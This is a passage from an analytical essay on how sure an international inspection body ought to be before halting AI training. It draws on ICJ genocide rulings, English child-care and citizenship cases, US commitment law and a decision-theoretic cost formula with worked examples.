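The definition of genocide also provides some of the protection that a high standard of proof is supposed to give. When the ICTY's appeals judges confirmed in 2004 that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide, they wrote that the gravity of the crime "is reflected in the stringent requirements" for a conviction. They named two requirements, specific intent and the targeting of the whole group or a substantial part of it, and said that these guard against convicting anyone of genocide lightly. The ICJ applies both requirements, so it makes some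 allowance for gravity in the definition and then more in the standard of proof. The ICTY did the same, but it was deciding whether to imprison people for decades.

The argument for requiring stronger proof is most persuasive when a judgment against a state effectively condemns particular people. The ICJ devoted five paragraphs of its 2026 judgment to hate speech by Senior General Min Aung Hlaing and the army. Officers discussed in this way are not parties to the case and have no lawyers of their own there. The Court should therefore be careful about what it attributes to named individuals, and might reasonably require more proof before attributing it. This concern does not apply to its findings about the state.

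### States that can walk away

The ICJ has no police, and it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, often in a treaty they joined decades earlier. A government that thinks the Court condemned it on weak evidence may ignore the judgment. Other governments may then avoid treaties that would expose them to similar suits. On this view, the Court needs a demanding standard of proof so that states will keep accepting its jurisdiction and complying with its judgments.

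There is little evidence that states' consent to the Court's jurisdiction depends on the standard of proof. The United States announced in October 1985 that it would stop accepting the Court's general jurisdiction, after the judges had decided to hear Nicaragua's case but before they had ruled on the facts. Governments can also join the Genocide Convention with a reservation that nobody may sue them at the Court without their agreement, as China, India and the United States have done. In both situations, the governments resisted being sued at all.

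The strict standard did not lead Myanmar to accept the outcome either. Before the hearings, Myanmar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it had confidence in the Court's "wisdom, independence, and impartiality". The day after the judgment, Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair. One case is weak evidence, though, and under a weaker standard Myanmar might have reacted more harshly or refused to take part from the start.

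The argument from consent also applies to the states that sue. A government that can't hope to meet the standard, because its opponent controls the evidence, has little reason to bring its next dispute to the Court. The Court needs a standard that both potential applicants and potential respondents can accept, which may not be the highest one available.

Staker offered a version of this argument that applies especially to genocide. Any party to the Genocide Convention may sue any other, and nobody checks the applicant's motives before the case begins, so a government might sue overzealously or in bad faith. Staker concluded that the Court could control this risk only by applying "the highest rigour" to the claim.

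Bad-faith claims are a real risk, and the risk would be greater under an AI agreement, because a government could gain a lead over a rival by getting the rival's training halted. But a high standard of proof is a poor way to discourage them. It takes effect only at judgment, which in Myanmar's case came seven years after The Gambia sued, and it defeats honest claims with incomplete evidence as well as dishonest ones. An early hearing on whether there is a case to answer would remove weak claims sooner, and orders to pay the other side's costs would make them more expensive to bring.

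### When the worst wrongs are the hardest to establish

One drawback of requiring stronger proof for graver charges is that an accused state can be held responsible for a minor breach on moderately good evidence, yet cleared of a much graver one when the evidence is just as good. Gaja found this result hard to explain in 2015.

A high standard of proof does more harm at the ICJ than in a criminal court. Criminal judges who doubt that a defendant had genocidal intent can often convict him of crimes against humanity instead, but the ICJ cannot rule on crimes against humanity in a case brought under the Genocide Convention. A high standard can therefore leave mass killings without any finding of responsibility, even where nobody seriously doubts that they were unlawful.

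The remedies give less reason for caution than prison sentences do. The Court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, but Ko Ko Hlaing had already told the judges that his government was committed to bringing people back from the camps in Bangladesh. Even if the finding of genocide were mistaken, that part of the order would require little beyond what Myanmar said it wanted to do. The duty to pay compensation is a heavier burden.

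Evidence of genocide is also hard to obtain, which would normally favour a lower standard. Bills explains that national courts may accept weaker proof when evidence is particularly hard to obtain, such as evidence of intent or of long, complex chains of events. A state accused of genocide usually holds the best evidence of both. If judges raise the standard because the charge is grave, and make no allowance for who holds the evidence, they encourage the accused state to withhold it. Withholding evidence still increases the state's risk of losing, as Just Security notes, but that risk shrinks as the standard rises.

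Staker argued that Myanmar had no obligation to cooperate with the UN fact-finding mission, and also objected that the mission's reports reflected "only one side of the story". Even if Myanmar had no such obligation, it was largely responsible for the reports being one-sided. A better objection was that the mission had relied on hundreds of anonymous people, most of them unknown to either party, so Myanmar could not test their accounts.

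The gravity of a charge is a good reason to put more effort into getting the facts right, since mistakes in either direction are more harmful. Better procedure, such as questioning more witnesses or viewing unedited interviews, should reduce both kinds of mistake. Raising the standard of proof only replaces some wrongful findings of genocide with wrongful failures to find it. Gravity is a much weaker reason to favour the accused state when the judges remain in doubt.

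### Findings that blame nobody

If inspectors find that an AI system has reached a capability threshold, and its developer reported every test honestly, the finding carries hardly any stigma because the developer has done nothing wrong. The developer may lose investors when training stops, but that loss is only financial. Some developers might even welcome the publicity, since the finding certifies that their system is unusually powerful. There is also no criminal verdict for the inspectors to contradict. The arguments from stigma and from agreement with criminal courts are therefore relevant only if the inspectors also accuse the developer of something, such as hiding test results, and then only to that accusation.

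The argument from rarity does not depend on blame, because an event can be improbable whether or not anyone is at fault. But inspectors would have to estimate the starting probability for the particular threshold and system. If each generation of systems is more capable than the last, a new system may be quite likely to cross a threshold that no earlier one reached, even if the consequences would be grave. Past findings would then be a poor guide to the starting probability.

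Governments' consent matters at least as much when a halt implies no wrongdoing. A government may leave the agreement over a halt that would cost its industry billions, even if the inspectors say it has been honest. But other governments will have joined for protection against dangerous systems trained abroad, and they may leave if the inspectors cannot act until they are almost certain. How sure the inspectors should be therefore depends on how much harm would come from halting a safe training run and from letting a dangerous one continue.

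## What the costs of error imply for the standard

A short formula turns those two harms into a standard of proof. Let P be the probability that an AI system is dangerous. If inspectors halt the training of a safe system, that is a false positive, which costs A. If they let a dangerous system continue, that is a false negative, which costs M. The expected cost of halting is (1 − P) × A, and the expected cost of continuing is P × M. Halting is the better choice when P × M is larger than (1 − P) × A. Rearranged, this gives:

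P > A / (A + M)

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in a 1968 Stanford Law Review article. He weighed the harm of convicting an innocent person against the harm of acquitting a guilty one, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's philosophy of law course notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*. *The Uncertainty of Proof*, a 1976 Melbourne University Law Review article, derives the same rule for juries.

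Any standard of proof therefore implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors. A 50 per cent standard treats the errors as equally bad. A 95 per cent standard makes sense only if a false positive is 19 times as bad as a false negative. If "fully conclusive" evidence means about 95 per cent certainty, the ICJ is acting as if wrongly holding a state responsible for genocide were 19 times as bad as wrongly failing to. The Court has never defended such a ratio, and it would be hard to defend even if stigma counts as a serious harm.

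A graver charge makes both errors worse, but Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying both harms by the same factor does not change the balance between them. If both errors become ten times as bad, A / (A + M) stays the same. Gravity raises the standard only if it increases the harm from false positives by a larger factor than the harm from false negatives. That may happen in criminal courts, where graver crimes bring longer sentences, though acquitting a murderer is also worse than acquitting a thief.

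### The percentages judges have in mind

Courts rarely attach numbers to their standards, but researchers have asked judges to do so. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed US federal judges by post. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The two sets of averages are very close. The last column applies the formula to the later survey.

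| Standard | Federal judges, 1981 | Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 | Implied cost of a false positive, relative to a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% | 9.1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75.0% | 73.4% | 2.8 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55.3% | 54.4% | 1.2 |

Judges varied considerably around these averages. In the later survey, the standard deviation for proof beyond reasonable doubt was seven percentage points. A judge one standard deviation below the average would convict at about 83 per cent, and a judge one above it at about 97 per cent. Small differences near the top of the scale imply large differences in how judges weigh the two errors: the first judge would treat a wrongful conviction as roughly 5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the second as roughly 33 times as bad.

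Twenty-one of the federal judges answered 100 per cent. Taken literally, this means that preventing any number of wrongful acquittals could not justify risking one wrongful conviction. Some were probably answering a different question, since one explained that the *reasonable* doubt remaining must be zero. Others told McCauliff that percentages were misleading because the standards call for qualitative judgment.

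An older study bears more directly on whether the standard rises with the gravity of the charge. Around 1970, researchers asked judges how probable guilt would have to be for them to convict someone of each of 14 crimes, including forgery and murder. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports that the answers differed only slightly. Those judges raised the standard for criminal cases as a class, but hardly raised it further for the worst crimes.

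Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) objected to using such methods in court at all, arguing that lawyers had greatly exaggerated their usefulness and that they conflict with other important values. One of Tribe's worries, according to McCauliff, was that jurors who hear that some risk of convicting the innocent is acceptable may become more willing to convict. This is a good reason not to read the formula to a jury. It matters less for officials deciding whether a machine is dangerous, because they will not be telling anyone that society has accepted a 5 per cent chance of punishing an innocent person.

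### A worked example

Suppose 20 per cent of new AI models are dangerous, and inspectors have a test that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test flags 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 160 in 240, or about 67 per cent. It clears the other 760, of which 40 are dangerous, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 5.3 per cent.

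Under a 50 per cent standard, the inspectors would halt the flagged models and let the cleared ones continue. Under a 95 per cent standard, they would never halt a model, because even after a positive result the probability is only 67 per cent.

Now suppose that a missed hazard is 20 times as bad as a needless halt. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Even a cleared model is more likely than that to be hazardous, so the inspectors should halt training whatever the result. In the table, each needless halt counts as a loss of 1 and each missed hazard as a loss of 20.

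| Policy for 1,000 models | Needless halts | Missed hazards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt (95% standard) | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Halt flagged models (50% standard) | 80 | 40 | 880 |
| Halt every model (4.8% standard) | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Errors under the demanding standard do by far the most harm. Compared with the 50 per cent standard, it avoids 80 needless halts but results in 160 more missed hazards. This is why the possibility of catastrophe is a reason to lower the standard of proof.

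The lowest standard has a different problem, because it makes the test irrelevant. Inspectors who will halt a model after either result have in effect banned it before testing, based on the 20 per cent starting probability and the 20 to 1 cost ratio, so the developer has no reason to cooperate with the test. The test is equally useless under the 95 per cent standard, because neither result would lead to a halt. The result affects the decision only if the threshold is between 5.3 and 67 per cent, which means a missed hazard is between half as bad and 18 times as bad as a needless halt.

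Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient before a test. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, considered HIV-positive patients in Uganda who had symptoms of tuberculosis but a negative result from the older sputum test. Research in Rwanda had put the threshold for treatment at only a 12 per cent probability of disease, because tuberculosis is severe and contagious and the treatment works well. A newer test, Xpert, misses about 39 per cent of cases in such patients. Decroo and colleagues estimated that if the probability of disease is above 28 per cent before the test, a negative Xpert result will not bring it below 12 per cent, so doctors may as well start treatment without the test.

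In the AI example, the equivalent point is about 18 per cent. The assumed starting probability of 20 per cent is only just above it. If one model in six were dangerous instead of one in five, a negative result would be enough to let training continue. Halting every model is too drastic a step to depend on such a small difference in a guessed probability.

### How the standard changes behaviour

The formula takes the mix of dangerous and safe models as given. Kaplow argues that this is a serious mistake when a court judges past conduct, because people adjust to the standard before they reach the court. A low standard deters harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones that might look suspicious. A high standard can even increase the number of wrongful findings if it weakens deterrence, because more harmful acts lead to more investigations, which bring more innocent people under suspicion.

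Decisions about future conduct are closer to the simple formula. When officials license a nuclear plant or approve a drug, they are mainly trying to prevent harm from that plant or drug, and Kaplow notes that they usually weigh harms and benefits instead of asking whether danger is more likely than not. An examiner should be surer of a driver's ability before licensing them to transport hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence. A trigger finding for AI is also mostly a decision about future conduct. A genocide judgment is mostly about the past, so its effect on other governments matters more. A lower standard might deter some governments from atrocities and make others wary of lawful operations against insurgents, and nobody knows how large either effect would be.

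Licensing also affects what people do beforehand. Drug companies, for example, choose their research with approval in mind, and AI developers might abandon risky designs early to avoid a halt. If they reduced the share of dangerous models from 20 to 5 per cent, a cleared model in the example would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and its training could continue even under the 4.8 per cent standard. But developers have this incentive only if a negative result can prevent a halt, which it can't if inspectors decide in advance to halt everything.

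### Disputed costs

Nobody has measured the 20 to 1 ratio, and estimates of how much harm a halt would do differ widely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". On this view, a permanent halt might harm existing people as much as a catastrophe would, or more, and the threshold could be 50 per cent or higher. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

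The cost of a missed hazard, M, is also easy to overstate, because it should include only the harm that a halt would prevent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having the current one in use. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but not the second. If halting training would prevent only half the expected harm in the example, M falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9.1 per cent. The inspectors should then let cleared models continue.

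These disputes are a reason to be cautious about any precise threshold, but they don't favour a traditional legal standard over the formula. A body that adopts a 95 per cent standard also takes a position on the costs of error, but without stating it.

People who disagree about how bad each error is can still agree on what to do. In the example, halting flagged models and clearing the rest is the best policy for anyone who thinks a missed hazard is between half as bad and 18 times as bad as a needless halt. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for volcano warnings. The analysis required a price for each death, and official figures range from $2.7 million in New Zealand to $12.5 million in the United States. Moderate warning thresholds remained worthwhile across a wide range of assumptions, with the costs of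 false alarms and missed eruptions varied by several orders of magnitude.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

This agreement no longer holds if someone treats the harm from a missed hazard as almost unlimited. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, quotes a 2013 calculation by Bostrom, who was then counting future people as well as existing ones. The calculation starts from an estimate that future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10<sup>52</sup> human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people.

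With figures like these, the formula can justify almost any halt. If a missed hazard is a million times as bad as a needless halt, the formula justifies a halt whenever the probability of danger exceeds about one in a million. In the example, nine independent negative results would bring a model below that threshold. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that the tests share a flaw that hides every dangerous model, the probability of danger can never fall below about one in 5,000, and no developer could end the halt by testing.

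One reply is that halting may also carry a tiny chance of vast harm. The halted model might have helped stop a pandemic, or the halt might give the lead to a government that takes fewer precautions. Once both sides include such possibilities, the ratio depends on guesses that no inspector can check. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes an alternative to ranking options by their expected value, partly because that method can require people to give up a sure benefit for a minuscule chance of an astronomical one.

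Inspectors can avoid settling that debate. They could require some evidence specific to the model, such as a positive result, before they consider the costs at all. At a ratio of 20 to 1, this would raise the total cost in the example only from 800 to 880. Someone who believes the ratio is a million to one will find the requirement reckless, because it lets 40 dangerous models through. But that person is in effect proposing a general ban, and governments should debate it as one, without adding a test that cannot change the outcome.

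### False alarms and compliance

The case for halting every model also assumes that everyone obeys. Designers of safety equipment usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators who come to distrust them respond more slowly or less often. *Behavioral Fatigue* describes reports of people dying in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides because several false alarms had made them unwilling to evacuate again.

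The evidence is less uniform than these reports suggest. Ardid and colleagues note that some studies of tornado warnings found that false alarms reduce compliance, while other research did not find that they reduce protective behaviour. Tsunami warnings are often false, yet people still evacuate. The volcano study also shows that a warning system with many false alarms can be valuable if people obey it. The forecasting model would have raised 40 false alarms at Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, but acting on every alarm could still have cut the losses by about 90 per cent. This calculation was made in hindsight, for a mountain where a false alarm means little more than closing some trails.

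Halting AI training costs far more than closing a trail, so the temptation to disobey is greater. In the worked example, very little disobedience is enough to reverse the result. If inspectors halt every model and developers ignore one halt in 40, the cost of that policy rises from 800 to 880, the same as halting only the flagged models with full compliance. If developers ignore half the halts, it rises to 2,400. Halting only the flagged models might provoke some disobedience too, but probably less, because two in three flagged models are dangerous, compared with one in five of all models.

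Everyone can see whether a volcano erupted after an evacuation, but nobody can see what an AI model would have done without a halt. Its developer can therefore always call the halt a false alarm, and the inspectors can't prove otherwise. The inspectors will keep governments' trust more easily if they sometimes clear a model, because this shows that their conclusions depend on the evidence.

### Short halts and better tests

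The example so far has assumed a lasting halt. A three-month halt costs much less but also prevents less harm, so it doesn't necessarily justify a lower standard of proof. If it costs a tenth as much as a lasting halt and prevents a tenth of the harm, the ratio is still 20 to 1 and the threshold is still 4.8 per cent.

A short halt warrants a lower standard of proof when the danger is concentrated in the near future, for example because the developer is about to release a model that nobody can recall. If a three-month delay would prevent half the harm at a tenth of the cost, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

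A short halt also gives inspectors time to learn more. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes this as an option value. Restraint now preserves the chance to stop later if new information shows that a technology is too dangerous, whereas development may be impossible to undo.

Suppose that a better test, ready in three months, will catch 95 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of safe ones. If the inspectors halt all 1,000 models until then and afterwards keep only the flagged ones halted, they will miss 10 hazards, halt 40 safe models permanently and delay the other 760 safe models by three months. The total cost is 316, compared with 800 for halting every model permanently. A model that the better test clears has only a 1.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, so its training can resume even under the 4.8 per cent standard. The better test therefore solves the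 problem that made the first one irrelevant, without requiring anyone to change the standard or agree on new costs.

The inspectors could also let training continue while they wait. If each dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of causing its harm during those three months, the expected loss would be about 620. That is less than the loss from a permanent halt for everyone but nearly twice the loss from a temporary one. Continuing could be the better choice if the danger during the wait were lower or if delay did more harm.

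Short halts can also become long ones. Inspectors who are still unsure after three months may ask for three more, and each extension may do more harm than the last. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one stopped advancing. A three-month halt would use up part of that lead, but a series of extensions could use all of it. Gan also stresses that extra time is valuable only if safety researchers use it to improve protection. Likewise, waiting for a better test makes sense only if somebody is building one and can say roughly when it will be ready.

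## Courts that make findings of danger

When a local council asks an English court to place a child in care, the judge faces a problem much like the inspectors'. A care order is meant to protect the child rather than punish anyone, and the harm may not have happened yet. Under the Children Act 1989, a court may make the order only if it is "satisfied" that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of poor parental care or being beyond parental control. The Act doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, or how sure the judge must be of the facts that make it seem likely.

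### Proved facts and assessed danger

In *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered a family with four daughters. When she was 15, the eldest told the police that her mother's partner had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury took 14 minutes to acquit him of rape. The local council still sought care orders for the three younger girls, relying solely on the eldest girl's allegation.

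After a seven-day hearing, the trial judge was unimpressed by the evidence of both the mother and her partner. He could not be sure the allegation was true, but he was "more than a little suspicious" and thought there was a real possibility that it was. He refused the orders, and the House of Lords upheld his decision by three votes to two.

Lord Nicholls, writing for the majority, divided the decision into two steps. The court first settles disputed facts about the past and present on the balance of probabilities. It then uses those facts to assess the danger, for which the threshold is lower. Nicholls read "likely" in the Act to include a real risk below 50 per cent, as a walker does when asking whether it is likely to rain. The harm had to be a real possibility that the court could not sensibly ignore, given "the nature and gravity of the feared harm".

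The gravity of the harm therefore favours protection at this stage. A 5 per cent chance that a parent will kill a child is surely too high to ignore, while a 5 per cent chance of a lesser injury might not be. This fits the cost formula, under which the required probability falls as the harm from a missed danger rises. The ICJ's 2007 judgment is similar in that the judges had to be highly certain of the facts, but the duty to prevent genocide arose once there was a serious risk.

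Nicholls thought the low threshold for future harm protected children and the need to prove facts protected parents. The Act requires less for temporary measures. A court can make an interim care order if there are "reasonable grounds for believing" that the conditions for a full order exist. The three younger girls had been under interim orders before the trial judge heard the case.

### Serious allegations under an unchanged standard

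Nicholls rejected a higher standard of proof for serious allegations, but he expected stronger evidence for them because the alleged events are rarer. The two ideas were easy to confuse. A government minister told Parliament that the judgment required "a higher standard of evidence" for serious allegations but did not affect the standard of proof, according to Hansard (2003), the parliamentary record.

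The House of Lords stated the rule more bluntly in Re B, another care case, in 2008. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported that Baroness Hale announced "loud and clear" that the standard was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less". She held that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor that of the consequences should change it. Judges could still consider how probable an event was to begin with, where relevant.

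On the same day, the House of Lords held in another case that the civil standard was "finite and unvarying", but that a tribunal might have to examine some facts "more critically or more anxiously" than others (LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2008)).

Unlike the ICJ, English family courts do not require stronger proof for graver allegations, even though they decide whether parents have raped or killed children, and few findings carry a worse stigma. The comparison has limits, because family courts usually sit in private, while the ICJ condemns states in public. But it shows that a court can take grave allegations seriously without raising its standard of proof.

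### When a suspicion counts as zero

In Re B, the trial judge held a 30-day hearing and could not find that a stepfather had more likely than not abused a girl. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings* (2008), written by barristers who took part in the case, the appellants asked the House of Lords to lower the standard so that a real possibility of past abuse would be enough. The trial judge had some sympathy with this reasoning, writing in *A Council v B & Ors* (2007) that in many contexts a finding of risk could "rationally, logically" rest on a real possibility that something had happened.

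The House of Lords unanimously refused to change the rule. Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as "a binary system in which the only values are zero and one". If judges think an event more likely than not, even by 51 per cent to 49, they treat it as having happened, and otherwise they treat it as not having happened.

Treating a past event as certain if it is more likely than not, and otherwise as if it never happened, is a reasonable way to decide who pays for a car crash, because the court must find for one side. It works less well for estimating danger, because it discards information about how likely the event was. Suppose a court thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that a man abused one girl, and a 60 per cent chance that he will abuse her sister if he did. If there is no other reason to suspect him, the sister's risk is 27 per cent, but the court must treat it as zero. In another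 family, the chance of past abuse is 55 per cent and the chance that the man will go on to abuse the sister if he did is 20 per cent. That sister's risk is only 11 per cent, but the court treats the past abuse as certain and her risk as 20 per cent. The court may therefore protect the sister in the second family and leave the one in the first at home, although she is in more danger.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who dissented in Re H, compared the court's task to giving air-raid warnings in 1940. Five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers may together justify a warning, even if none of them is more likely than not to be correct. The warning is justified because five people reported aircraft, whether or not any of them was right.

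He conceded more than he needed to when he said that nobody could logically combine five unproved sightings into proof that bombers were coming. If each sighting had an independent 30 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be 83 per cent, which easily meets the ordinary civil standard.

The majority objected that the council's case rested on suspicion instead of fact. But the trial judge had found that the eldest girl's account had been consistent from the start, that the man had lied when he said he was never alone with any of the children, and that the mother had tried to stop another daughter from talking to social workers. These facts made abuse a real possibility without proving it. Nicholls replied that the facts led "nowhere relevant" unless they showed that the abuse had happened. Browne-Wilkinson's argument was logically stronger, because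 a proved fact can raise the probability of danger without proving how the danger arose.

Lord Nicholls had a stronger argument about fairness. If a real possibility of past abuse were enough, parents facing credible but inconclusive evidence would in effect have to disprove it. They could lose their children over something that probably never happened. The other dissenter, Lord Lloyd, pointed out that even when the Act's conditions are met, the judge must still decide whether an order would be good for the child, and could choose supervision at home instead of removal. That discretion reduces the unfairness to parents but does not remove it. The majority's rule is best understood as a decision to protect families from the state, even though it leaves some endangered children without help.

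### Deportation and citizenship

English courts do not apply this rule to every danger. In 1998 the Home Secretary refused to let Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion, stay in Britain permanently and decided to deport him, alleging that he had recruited British Muslims for militant training and raised money for fighters abroad. A special tribunal considered each allegation separately and required it to meet "a high civil balance of probabilities". The tribunal found none of them proved and allowed his appeal.

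In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords sent the case back to the tribunal, holding that the tribunal should have assessed it as a whole. Lord Steyn thought it could not be right that a minister who reasonably believed someone "may be a real threat" had to let him stay because the threat had not been proved to the civil standard.

The judges disagreed about how to treat past conduct. Lord Slynn thought fairness required the government to prove specific past acts on the balance of probabilities before anyone assessed the overall danger, much as in Re H. Lord Hoffmann thought the concept of a standard of proof was "not particularly helpful" when the question was "the extent of future risk". He would have considered the probability of harm together with the importance of the security interest and the "serious consequences of deportation for the deportee".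 The judgment came a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Hoffmann had written his opinion before them.

The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, follows Hoffmann's approach. *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) concerned a woman who had lived with her husband and children in Syrian territory held by Islamic State. The government took away her British citizenship in 2017. She argued that the tribunal hearing her appeal should have decided on the balance of probabilities whether she had aligned herself with the group.

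The UK Supreme Court disagreed. "A risk is a possibility", it reasoned, so evidence can establish a risk without proving anything on the balance of probabilities. The judges quoted Browne-Wilkinson's air-raid story with approval. They added that if a person in U3's position denied ever having been in Syria, and the tribunal thought she was probably telling the truth, the government could still win unless there was no real possibility that she had been there.

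The court also gave great weight to the minister's judgment, because ministers receive expert intelligence advice and answer to Parliament. But its reasoning about risk does not depend on this deference. It cited a 2023 ruling that allows the Parole Board, which itself decides whether to release prisoners, to take unproved allegations into account. An international body that made its own trigger findings would be more like the Parole Board than like a court reviewing a minister's decision.

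Comparing the burdens on the people affected does not easily reconcile these cases with Re H. U3 lost her citizenship and remained in Syria while relatives in Britain looked after her children, which seems at least as harsh as a care order. The feared harm was potentially much greater, and the judges mentioned the Manchester Arena bombing. Greater harm is a good reason to act on a smaller chance of it, but it does not explain why a suspicion about the past carries some weight in a citizenship case and none in a care case. The wording of the two statutes and the minister's role explain some of the difference, but the logic of risk is the same in both.

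The approach in U3 also has a drawback, because a person can persuade the tribunal that the central allegation is probably false and still lose. This makes it very difficult to clear one's name, especially when some of the evidence is secret, as it was in U3's case.

### Confinement without blame

American law gives people more protection when the state wants to confine them in a hospital. Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness. After the police arrested him in 1975 for threatening his mother, she asked a Texas court to commit him to a state hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was ill and did not dispute the evidence of his threats and assaults, so almost the only question at trial was whether he was probably dangerous, which he denied.

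In Addington v. Texas (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the state needed at least "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital against their will. The Court accepted that commitment was not a punishment, but thought the loss of liberty and the stigma were still serious. It reasoned that a person facing them should not have to "share equally with society the risk of error".

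The judges also declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They reasoned that doctors and relatives would keep watching the patient and could correct a mistaken commitment, whereas a sick person wrongly released might go without treatment. Psychiatric predictions were also so uncertain that the state might never meet the criminal standard. In the worked example, inspectors bound by a 95 per cent standard could likewise never halt a model.

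The court's weighing of the two errors is less convincing. It thought the possible injury to the patient was "significantly greater than any possible harm to the state", but a dangerous patient may injure or kill other people. American judges put "clear and convincing" at about 75 per cent, which implies that wrongly confining a harmless person is three times as bad as wrongly releasing a dangerous one. That ratio may be defensible for a patient who might hit somebody, but it would be much harder to defend if the danger were an epidemic.

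A law can also combine a high standard of proof with a low threshold of danger. Suppose excellent studies show that one in five patients with a certain history becomes violent. This could be clear and convincing evidence of a 20 per cent risk. The state can then win under a high standard if the law allows confinement at that level of risk, but it will lose, however good the studies are, if the law requires violence to be more likely than not. Lawmakers therefore have to decide both how great the danger must be and how sure the court must be that it reaches that level.

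Four years later, in Jones v. United States (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted the balance of probabilities for confining people whom a criminal court had acquitted because of insanity. They could be confined for as long as Addington could. But the Supreme Court could accept weaker proof of the rest of the case because the criminal court had already found beyond reasonable doubt that they committed the act. A mistake would also be easier to correct, since they were entitled to a hearing within 50 days at which they could seek release.

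### Purpose and burden

All these measures were meant to prevent harm, but the standards of proof ranged from a real possibility to clear and convincing evidence. If a measure is protective, a high standard cannot be justified on the ground that the court is punishing someone, but the burden on the person affected may still justify one. Halting AI training would not imprison anyone or break up a family, so Addington offers only limited support for requiring more than a balance of probabilities. That support would be stronger if the halt lasted for years and ruined a company, and weaker if it ended as soon as the developer passed a new test.

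Such a body would also have to decide what to do with facts it could not prove. Under the rule in Re H, it would have to ignore a credible report of a dangerous test result if the report was only 45 per cent likely to be true. Under the approach in U3, it could order a halt partly because of that report. The second approach is better for estimating danger if the inspectors weight the report by its probability. To protect developers from rumours, they could also require a proved fact about the system itself, such as a test result they had reproduced, before ordering a lasting halt.

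## Is a finding that halts AI training an accusation or a warning?

A body could halt AI training because it finds that a system has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended computers without human help. It could instead find that the system is likely to cause a catastrophe, or that a named state or developer broke a rule, for example by hiding test results. Only the last of these findings is an accusation.

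A threshold finding describes what an AI system can do, and its developer may have done everything right. The likelihood of catastrophe also depends on who can use the system, how well the developer guards it against theft, and whether it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A finding that catastrophe is likely therefore implies some criticism of the developer if better safeguards were available. It is still a hazard finding, because a careful developer may have built something nobody knows how to make safe. A breach finding concerns conduct, and it can be true even if the system is harmless.

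A system can cross a threshold without making catastrophe likely. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the American developer's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. An agreement that halted training at that threshold might have stopped Anthropic, while one that halted it only if catastrophe was likely would not have.

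### Acting on what nobody can rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having determined that it needed them. The company worried that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold for this risk, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it, so doubt counted in favour of caution. Anthropic had cleared an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it could remove the new protections if further tests cleared Opus 4.

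These precautions were much less of a burden than a halt would have been. The filters that blocked dangerous answers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and might occasionally block a harmless question, but Anthropic still released the model. The case supports a very low standard of proof for such safeguards, but is less informative about stopping work altogether.

Another American developer, OpenAI, came closer to a real halt in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

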